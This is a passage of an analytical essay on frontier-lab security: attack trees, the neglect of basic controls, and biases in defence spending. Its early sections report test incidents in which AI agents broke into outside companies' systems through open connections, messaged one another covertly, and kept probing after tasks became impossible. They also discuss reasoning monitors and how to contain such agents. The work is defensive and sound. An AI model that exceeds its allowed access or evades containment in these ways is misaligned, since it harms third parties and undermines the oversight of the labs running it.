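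The rule makes stopping the default, which is usually right when a pause costs little. If pausing a test costs $20,000 and a breach would cost $5 million, a lab should pause whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.4 percent. To justify continuing the test, the responders in June would have needed to be more than 99.6 percent sure that the activity was harmless.

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. OpenAI had similar monitors in July, but they did not run on these evaluations. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had by then tuned its monitoring to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch something new.

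### One testing company, several labs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during hacking exercises that ran in an environment operated by the security-testing company Irregular.

These models did not have to break through any isolation, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left an internet connection open. Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic wrote that checking every path to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Both are basic controls. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

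Meta then disclosed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service during a test. Irregular, the testing vendor, called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). OpenAI also reported an incident involving Irregular. EDRM (2026) notes that it was separate from the intrusion at Hugging Face. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) cites a CNBC report linking all three labs to Irregular.

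Irregular was therefore a shared leaf in the attack trees of competing companies. Suppose three labs each have a 5 percent chance per year of running tests in an environment with an open connection. If each has its own environment, the chance that at least one lab is affected is 14 percent, and the chance that all three are is about 1 in 8,000. If they share one environment, both chances are 5 percent. The average number of affected labs is the same either way, so sharing a testing company isn't necessarily a mistake. A shared supplier can also fix a fault for everyone at once, but the labs can't count on each other's tests to reveal a fault.

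Each lab can reduce this risk by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before a test starts. This check might take an hour, and if it catches nine in ten open connections, a lab's risk falls from 5 to 0.5 percent. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after the incidents, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. At the $1,500 per person-day assumed earlier, 150 people cost $4.5 million a month.

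### Why agents start probing

The three incidents involved six test runs. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic later found a fourth, which its first search had missed. That brings the total to seven runs out of about 141,000, or one in 20,000. The rate for ordinary agents is probably lower, since these models were doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards. Four of the seven runs attacked the same organisation, so they aren't seven independent cases.

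A lab that carried out 100,000 similar runs would still expect about five such events. Halving the rate would leave a 92 percent chance of at least one, while cutting it a hundredfold would reduce the chance to 5 percent. OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in its hacking evaluation more than a hundredfold. That is a large effect for a change that takes little work, although OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary. The change also does less against an outsider trying to override the agent's instructions.

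Impossible tasks seem to encourage probing. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through the shared service. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but a configuration error kept the test running, and the model then reached an outside company's machine.

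Before a test, a lab should therefore check that an agent can end it. The lab should also remove tasks that nobody has shown to be solvable, unless it needs them to measure the limits of a model's ability.

### The order for agent infrastructure

The next table assigns invented monthly probabilities to the steps in the tree. With enough runs, some agent will probably make an attempt, so the calculation treats that step as certain. It also assumes the other steps are independent.

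| Control bought alone | Leaf it changes | Chance of reaching a forbidden system |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 40% |
| Alerts with a rule and a switch for stopping runs | Finish before anyone stops the agent: 0.8 to 0.3 | 15% |
| Fewer and narrower shared services | Go through a shared service: 0.3 to 0.05 | 25% |
| Separate, narrow credentials | Use a credential that opens too much: 0.2 to 0.02 | 30% |
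| Testing isolation before each run | Use an open path: 0.05 to 0.005 | 38% |
| Virtual-machine sandboxes | Break out of the sandbox: 0.05 to 0.01 | 38% |

The ability to stop an agent quickly helps most because every route depends on the agent not being stopped in time. The sandboxes remove only 4 percent of the risk if the lab buys them first, because the agent has easier ways out. If the lab buys them last, after the other four controls, they remove 31 percent of the remaining risk, lowering it from 3.6 percent to 2.5 percent.

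| Rank | Control | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alerts on every workload, a rule that unexplained ones lead to a stop, and a tested off switch | Strengthens the step that all routes share |
| 2 | No outgoing connections except through a few restricted services, with a test from inside before each run | Closes the likeliest route, and the test costs very little |
| 3 | Separate, narrow, short-lived credentials, with none left in old systems | Limits what one leak exposes |
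| 4 | Virtual-machine sandboxes and a second, independent network layer | Contains agents that find unknown flaws, once the easier routes are closed |
| 5 | Monitoring of agents' reasoning, and continuous attacks on the lab's own defences by AI agents | Improves the first four controls but can't replace them |

The first three are basic controls. A lab that already has them should go straight to the fourth, particularly if it tests models for hacking ability.

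Which control ranks first depends on whether the alerts work. Restricting shared services should come first if exercises show that the lab stops fewer than about half of its misbehaving agents in time, or if an agent could do its worst damage within seconds. A hijacked email agent can forward a confidential document before anyone reads an alert, so for agents that handle customers' data, narrow credentials and a human check on risky actions should move to the top.

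Some agents need the internet to work, which removes much of the benefit of the second control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online after the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Muncaster reports that independent researchers worked out that agents doing web research for OpenAI had left about 18,000 messages for one another on a little-known German wiki. For agents like these, a lab has to rely more on monitoring whole sequences of actions, because each step may look ordinary by itself.

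Virtual-machine sandboxes should rank higher if a red team can easily break out of the existing sandboxes, or if the agents run near the weights, where an escape could lead to a loss the lab can't reverse. Agents that don't need the weights should run on a separate network with no path to them, and agents that do should work behind the same egress limit as the staff.

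## Why basic controls are neglected

Many of the intrusions described so far got past a basic control that someone had left unfinished. A common complaint in the security industry is that organisations buy sophisticated protection while neglecting the basics. The complaint combines three claims:

- Organisations do too little basic security.
- They buy too much sophisticated security.
- They would be safer if they moved money from sophisticated controls to basic ones.

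One of these claims can be true while another is false. If a lab underfunds everything, the first is true, the second is false, and the third could be true or false.

### What the evidence supports

There is good evidence that organisations neglect basic controls. Verizon's 2025 breach report found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the known flaws it tracked in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of their networks, and that the typical fix took 32 days. The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* found that 40 percent of businesses used two-factor login, but most British businesses are small, so this figure is weak evidence about a lab with its own security department.

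There is hardly any data on the second claim. The market researcher Gartner forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025, but it divides the total into software, services and network security. A login system and a confidential-computing product could both count as software. Staff hours spent patching software and deleting old accounts mostly don't appear in such totals.

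Support for the third claim is mostly opinion. For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, most of them heads of security at large organisations. Unprompted, 29 percent said their peers were spending money in the wrong areas. While 46 percent thought their own organisation spent about the right amount, only 7 percent thought their peers did. Either the sample was unusually well run or executives judge themselves more kindly than others. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and found most of the participants.

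Breach statistics can't settle whether labs neglect basic controls, although people often cite them as if they could. Attackers take the cheapest remaining route, which may still exploit a basic weakness after a lab has spent its money as well as possible. In the invented attack tree, the best $3 million purchase made theft four times as expensive, but the cheapest route still began with stolen credentials.

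There is even less public evidence about AI labs. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on security at frontier companies, puts their protection at roughly RAND's SL3, which is too low to stop states. It also lists several lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about the Mythos Preview model early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. In April, a group of users reached Mythos Preview without permission through a contractor's access.

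Anthropic also had some more advanced controls by then. Its February 2026 risk report describes a rule that only approved programs may run, which RAND assigns to SL4. The report also describes a limit on outgoing data, but this limit works at the network level, and SL4 requires a hardware limit.

Anthropic therefore fits the complaint, since it has advanced controls but has also had basic lapses. This doesn't show that the advanced work caused the lapses, because different people probably manage a bandwidth limit and a publishing system. Anthropic also publishes more about its controls than OpenAI does, which makes the contrast easier to see. Outsiders can't see the labs' security budgets, so they can't test whether moving money from advanced controls to basic ones would help.

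Labs therefore probably do neglect basic controls, but a lab that expects states to attack it probably doesn't have too many sophisticated ones. The essay recommends that labs protect internal models riskier than their leading public one against at least RAND's OC4 attackers. Some of these models have no safeguards because researchers removed them for testing. By that standard, labs have too few sophisticated controls.

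### Work that nobody owns

Basic security work often creates Varian's free-rider problem within a single company, because one team does the work and other teams get most of the benefit. Suppose an old login service connects ten teams, and retiring it would take $20,000 of one team's time. If that reduced each team's expected losses by $5,000, the lab would avoid $50,000 in expected losses at a cost of $20,000. But the team doing the work would save only $5,000 itself, so it has no financial reason to start.

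A special project avoids neglect because it has a leader, a budget and a completion date. Basic work, such as keeping an accurate list of servers, gets little recognition.

Moore and colleagues found government officials who were responsible for security but had little control over spending. One state executive was responsible for the security of systems that the counties chose and paid for. Heads of security at federal departments had authority over their departments' agencies on paper but little control over the agencies' budgets, so they couldn't invest in security across the whole department.

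Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beyond the firewall* (2026), which draws on interviews, reports that better-run organisations share responsibility for security across departments instead of leaving it to one team. That helps only if each department knows which systems are its own, because a forgotten server that all departments are responsible for will probably go unpatched.

If ownership is the main problem, gaps should cluster where one team's or company's responsibility ends and another's begins. Several incidents fit this pattern. OpenCode lost customers' keys from a system it was retiring, and Anthropic's test models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding with a supplier. But these are only cases that became public, and nobody has counted how many gaps inside labs have a clear owner who didn't fix them.

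### Buyers who can't judge quality

A buyer can see whether a security product has a good interface but not whether it will stop next year's attack. Customers who can't tell good products from bad won't pay extra for good ones, so sellers have little reason to make them, a point Moore and colleagues trace to the security engineer Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security Is Hard*. Economists call this situation a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

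*The Market for Silver Bullets* (Ian Grigg, 2008) argues that sellers of security, unlike sellers of used cars, don't know how good their products are, because attackers decide what gets tested and when. Buyers don't know either, so they look for a purchase they can defend if something goes wrong. The safest choice for a manager's career is whatever everyone else has bought, because a breach then looks like bad luck.

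The interviews give this account mixed support. In the executives' favour, 85 percent said they had as much information as they needed to choose a control. Their methods were also more careful than simple copying. The 82 percent who used Gartner's reports did so mostly to narrow the field, and many larger firms then tried the finalists side by side on their own systems. When executives ranked their ways of setting priorities, "what peers are doing" came last.

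But "industry best practices" ranked first or close to it, and a best practice is largely what peers have agreed to do. Executives also said peer feedback was the most valuable information for choosing a product. Moore and colleagues point out that the executives trusted their methods while large breaches continued, and suggest that the executives may have relied too much on measures of process and too little on results.

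Pressure to buy something impressive may come from above the security team. One executive said in an interview that managers wanted biometric login because everyone else was getting it. He refused because it would have raised help-desk costs without stopping the attacks he expected. *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study of company boards, found that directors without security expertise often ask questions such as "How are we doing?" Some rely on the head of security to teach them how to oversee security, which makes it hard for them to notice if that person has the priorities wrong.

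Grigg's argument implies that organisations will adopt the controls others can see and do less well at those others can't. This doesn't by itself mean that buyers will neglect the basics, because most lists of best practice begin with them. But a lab could announce that every employee has a security key and still have hundreds of old accounts that don't require one.

### Passing the audit

Compliance can widen the gap between having a control and running it well. An auditor can quickly check that a company owns a patching tool, but checking that the tool reaches every machine takes much longer. The company in the earlier example had strong login on 1,900 of its 2,000 accounts, so it could truthfully tell an auditor that it had strong login.

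Moore and colleagues asked executives for their main reasons for investing in security. Compliance and reducing perceived risk were by far the most common answers. Several executives said citing a compliance duty was the surest way to get money, although one remarked that "good compliance does not equal good security". Of the four who felt senior managers didn't support them, three relied mainly on compliance arguments to get larger budgets.

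Audits also take up time. One federal executive managed several hundred systems under a yearly review that began in January. The inspectors delivered their report in November, so some findings were ten months old when he started planning repairs. By late January, the inspectors were asking about his progress.

In a risk framework, an organisation lists and ranks its own risks. This is meant to make people think harder than a checklist does, but it doesn't always work. At one firm, the security team often skipped the ten highest risks on its list and worked on the eleventh, because the staff thought that one mattered most.

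If labs neglect basic controls because they focus on compliance, their controls should look complete on paper but leave some systems uncovered, and should be strongest where the rules are most specific. The new state laws on AI specify few controls for model weights, so they would probably encourage labs to write good documentation more than to buy any particular control. This explanation fits banks and government agencies better than AI labs, which have had few binding security rules until recently.

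### Controls that slow everyone down

Stronger login may interrupt every employee every day. An egress limit may take eight engineers a year to build, but most researchers will seldom notice a well-built one. A manager who wants to avoid complaints could therefore prefer the egress limit even when stronger login would reduce more risk.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of resistance matters. Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025), in *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity*, surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the United States and found that cultural resistance was among the main barriers to security, along with limited resources and a shortage of skilled people. One of Moore's executives estimated that a whole firm takes most of a year to adjust to new firewalls. He replaced equipment in stages so that only a third of the firm was disrupted at a time.

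Friction doesn't explain every neglected control. If it did, the most annoying controls would be in the worst condition, and those that work in the background would be in good order. But Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI's forum through an unpatched image component, and installing the patch would have bothered hardly anyone in research.

Some neglect is also reasonable. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued that people are often right to ignore security advice, because the experts who give it ignore the value of users' time. He calculated that if internet users spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for phishing, the time spent would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the losses from phishing.

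The same calculation has a different result at a frontier lab because the possible loss is much larger. At the staff costs assumed earlier, a minute a day from each of 1,000 employees costs a lab $575,000 a year. If a theft of weights would cost $500 million, a control that takes this much time is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 0.12 percentage points.

That is doubtful, given how little training helped staff in the experiment at a Californian health system. A lab could drop the advice and buy security keys instead. Herley's argument supports removing basic controls that waste time, but not leaving effective ones unfinished.

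His example also leaves out a conflict of interest. Phishing victims in his calculation lose their own money, so they can weigh their own time against it. A researcher who skips a control saves a minute, but the lab and the public bear nearly all the loss if someone steals the weights, so a choice that is rational for the researcher may be bad for everyone else.

### What six weeks of delay buys

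Security can also cause one long delay at a lab. In the clearest public case, Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic would delay training its next model. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, according to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's warning that the company could extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

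Anthropic hasn't published what the six-week delay will cost. Suppose it costs a lab $100 million a week in lost sales and lost lead. The total would be $600 million, or 200 times the $3 million that the hypothetical lab spent on login and an egress limit. If a theft would do $10 billion of harm to the lab and everyone else, the delay would have to lower the chance of theft by six percentage points to justify its cost on security grounds alone. Any improvement in the model's alignment would also help offset the cost.

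On these numbers, security work costs least when a lab finishes it before it holds up research. A lab that neglects an inventory of its servers for two years may save a few salaries but later delay its research by weeks.

Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used the computers for later training stages anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be a serious deception and that someone inside would probably expose it. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing the original schedule. Anthropic hasn't said how much of the time will go to basic controls, so the case is evidence about how much security work can delay a lab, but not about how a lab divides its effort.

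The six-week delay does show that leaders can make time for security if they choose to, but it is also a very visible measure. Amodei writes that job candidates often join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that competitors become interested in a practice once they hear that it is attracting people. If so, this recruiting benefit probably favours measures that outsiders can see, such as a delay that makes the news, over basic controls such as closing forgotten accounts, which give a lab little to announce.

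### Money arrives faster than people

A shortage of staff could explain much of the neglect, even if no one made a mistake. In Moore's study, 88 percent of executives said their budgets had grown, and most said that getting money wasn't hard. Managers who refused a request often doubted that the security team could carry out so many projects. One executive lost a candidate to an employer who offered $30,000 more.

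An organisation that has money but can't hire tends to buy products, which then need people to run them. If a team of ten buys six products and each takes half of one person's time, the team has the equivalent of three fewer people for patching and account reviews. Buying advanced tools can therefore weaken basic controls, even if every tool is worth having. One executive said he wasn't getting full use of his security software because his staff couldn't operate all its features.

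These interviews date from about 2015, and a frontier lab can outbid most employers. It can also move its own engineers into security, as Anthropic did after the incidents with its test models. But money doesn't remove the difficulty of finishing a basic control at scale. Suppose a lab has 5,000 machines and can patch 95 percent of them automatically for $10 each, while each of the rest needs $2,000 of manual work:

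- First 4,750 machines: $47,500
- Last 250 machines: $500,000

A manager who looks at the cost per machine will want to stop after patching 95 percent of 5,000 machines, which leaves an attacker 250 to choose from. Deleting unused machines would often be cheaper than patching them, but someone first has to find out which ones are unused.

### How people divide a defence budget

The explanations so far assume that people would choose well if they had the right incentives and enough staff. In *Network defense and behavioral biases* (2021), Woods, Abdallah and colleagues at Purdue University tested this assumption with 91 students and analysed the decisions of 87 of them. Each student divided 24 units of defence among the steps of a small attack graph, and a computer then attacked along the route the student had left weakest. Students played ten rounds on each of five networks and earned about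 $20 on average, with more for successful defences.

One network had two routes of two steps each, which joined before a final step that both shared. The chance that *x* units would stop an attack at a step was

1 − e^(−x/18.2)

The best plan is to put all 24 units on the shared step, because a unit there protects both routes, while a unit anywhere else protects only one.

Woods and colleagues expected people to miss this because of probability weighting, the tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for it is

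w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^α)

Here *p* is the true probability and w(p) is the probability a person perceives. If α is 1, the person sees probabilities correctly, and lower values mean more distortion. With α at 0.6, the 5 percent protection from a single unit seems like 15 percent, while the 73 percent protection from 24 units seems like 61 percent. A few units on each step therefore look more useful than they are.

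The table shows what different choices would achieve on this network. The chances follow from the formula above.

| How the defender divides 24 units | Units on the shared step | Chance of stopping the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the shared step | 24 | 73% |
| The best-looking plan to someone with α = 0.6 | 19 | 69% |
| Equal amounts on all five steps | 4.8 | 55% |

Only 26 percent of the students put everything on the shared step. About 40 percent put less there than even very strong probability weighting could explain. Another likely cause was a habit of spreading money evenly over the available options. As the table shows, that habit can do much more damage than misjudged probabilities.

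Another network tested the habit more directly with a cross-link between two routes. The link needed no defence, because any attacker using it also had to pass steps that a sensible defender would already have protected. About a third of the students spent nothing on the link, but 46 percent spent more than one unit on average. Each extra unit that a student wasted on it was associated with about 3.4 fewer units on the shared step in the first network. Some students also preferred to stop attackers early and overspent on the first steps, although the game did not reward early stops.

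The evidence for probability weighting is weaker. Woods and colleagues measured each student's α in a separate task, and its correlation with spending on the shared step was only 0.26. Students with more distorted perceptions also wasted more on the useless link. Probability weighting shouldn't affect that spending, so the measure may partly reflect how well students handled the mathematics. In a network with one long route and one short one, the theory predicted that biased students would spend less on the long route, but more than half of all students spent more on it.

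*MORSHED* (Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) reports similar results from a related experiment, which tested 145 students on two networks. Of these students, 27 percent put everything on the critical step and 29 percent put nothing on the useless one. The two studies share several authors and much of their design, so they don't independently confirm each other.

MORSHED also estimates how much such biases could increase losses in larger systems, using models of power grids, industrial controls, an online shop and internet telephony. A strongly biased defender, with α at 0.4, lost between 2.4 and 18.7 times as much as an unbiased one. When half the defenders were unbiased, the ratio was between 1.3 and 5.9. These losses were calculated from the models rather than observed. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah,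 Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) proves that probability weighting can even lead defenders to spend in ways that make their own systems more vulnerable.

Results from students may largely apply to security chiefs. Woods and colleagues cite a review of 13 experiments comparing students with professionals, only one of which found that the professionals behaved more as standard economic theory predicts. Another study found that security professionals calculated expected values better than students but still had systematic biases. Engineering students did better than other students on the step shared by the attack paths, so a lab's staff might too.

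The students also had an easier problem than a lab does, because they could see the whole network and knew the exact probabilities. A lab that may have overlooked a route has some reason to spread its spending. Spreading can also be right when the first units spent on each step have more effect than later ones. In a version of the game with steeply diminishing returns, the best plan put only about 16 of the 24 units on the shared step.

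The experiments suggest that people spend too little on steps that many routes share and too much on minor ones. They don't directly support the complaint about neglected basics, since none of the steps was labelled basic or sophisticated. In the invented weights tree, every route involves moving the data out, so underspending on shared steps would lead a lab to underfund the egress limit, which is a sophisticated control. For agent infrastructure, it would lead a lab to underfund alerts and an off switch, which are basic.

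### Remedies a lab can try

Each cause leaves different traces, so a lab can find out which causes apply before choosing a remedy. It could ask why each of the last twenty basic gaps its red team found was still open. Gaps on systems that no team claims suggest unclear ownership, while controls that staff had switched off or worked around suggest friction. If the responsible team knew about a gap and the repair had been waiting for months, the lab probably has too few people.

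| Cause | Remedy | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | Name a person for each system, and publish each team's patch times | One executive told Moore and colleagues that divisions began competing for better grades; no controlled test |
| Quality is hard to see | Try products side by side, then have a red team attack them | Common at large firms; Moore and colleagues didn't measure whether it led to better choices |
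| Audits reward having a product | Report coverage and test results instead of ownership | US officials had high hopes for continuous measurement in 2015; the interviews give no results |
| Friction | Ask staff what slows them down, and replace tasks with tools such as security keys | Studies support the protection from keys; *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends staff surveys but cites no test |
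| Too few people | Count the staff time each product needs before buying it, and train people internally | Some firms train their own recruits; no measured effect on basic controls |
| Misjudged probabilities and even spreading | Calculate the best allocation from the attack tree, and practise with feedback | Students improved slightly; software that guides defenders worked in simulation |

Practice seems to help only slowly. In MORSHED, students' average spending on the critical step rose by about one unit out of 24 over ten rounds. The simulated defenders needed about 100 rounds before they had a 90 percent chance of choosing well. A lab can't learn from 100 thefts, but it can run many exercises on its own attack tree. Software can also calculate the best allocation without any practice.

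Labs could test several of these remedies at little cost. A lab with 40 teams could publish patch times for 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare them with the other 20 after three months. If the teams with published times patched faster without more staff, the lab would have better evidence that report cards work than any of the interviews provide.
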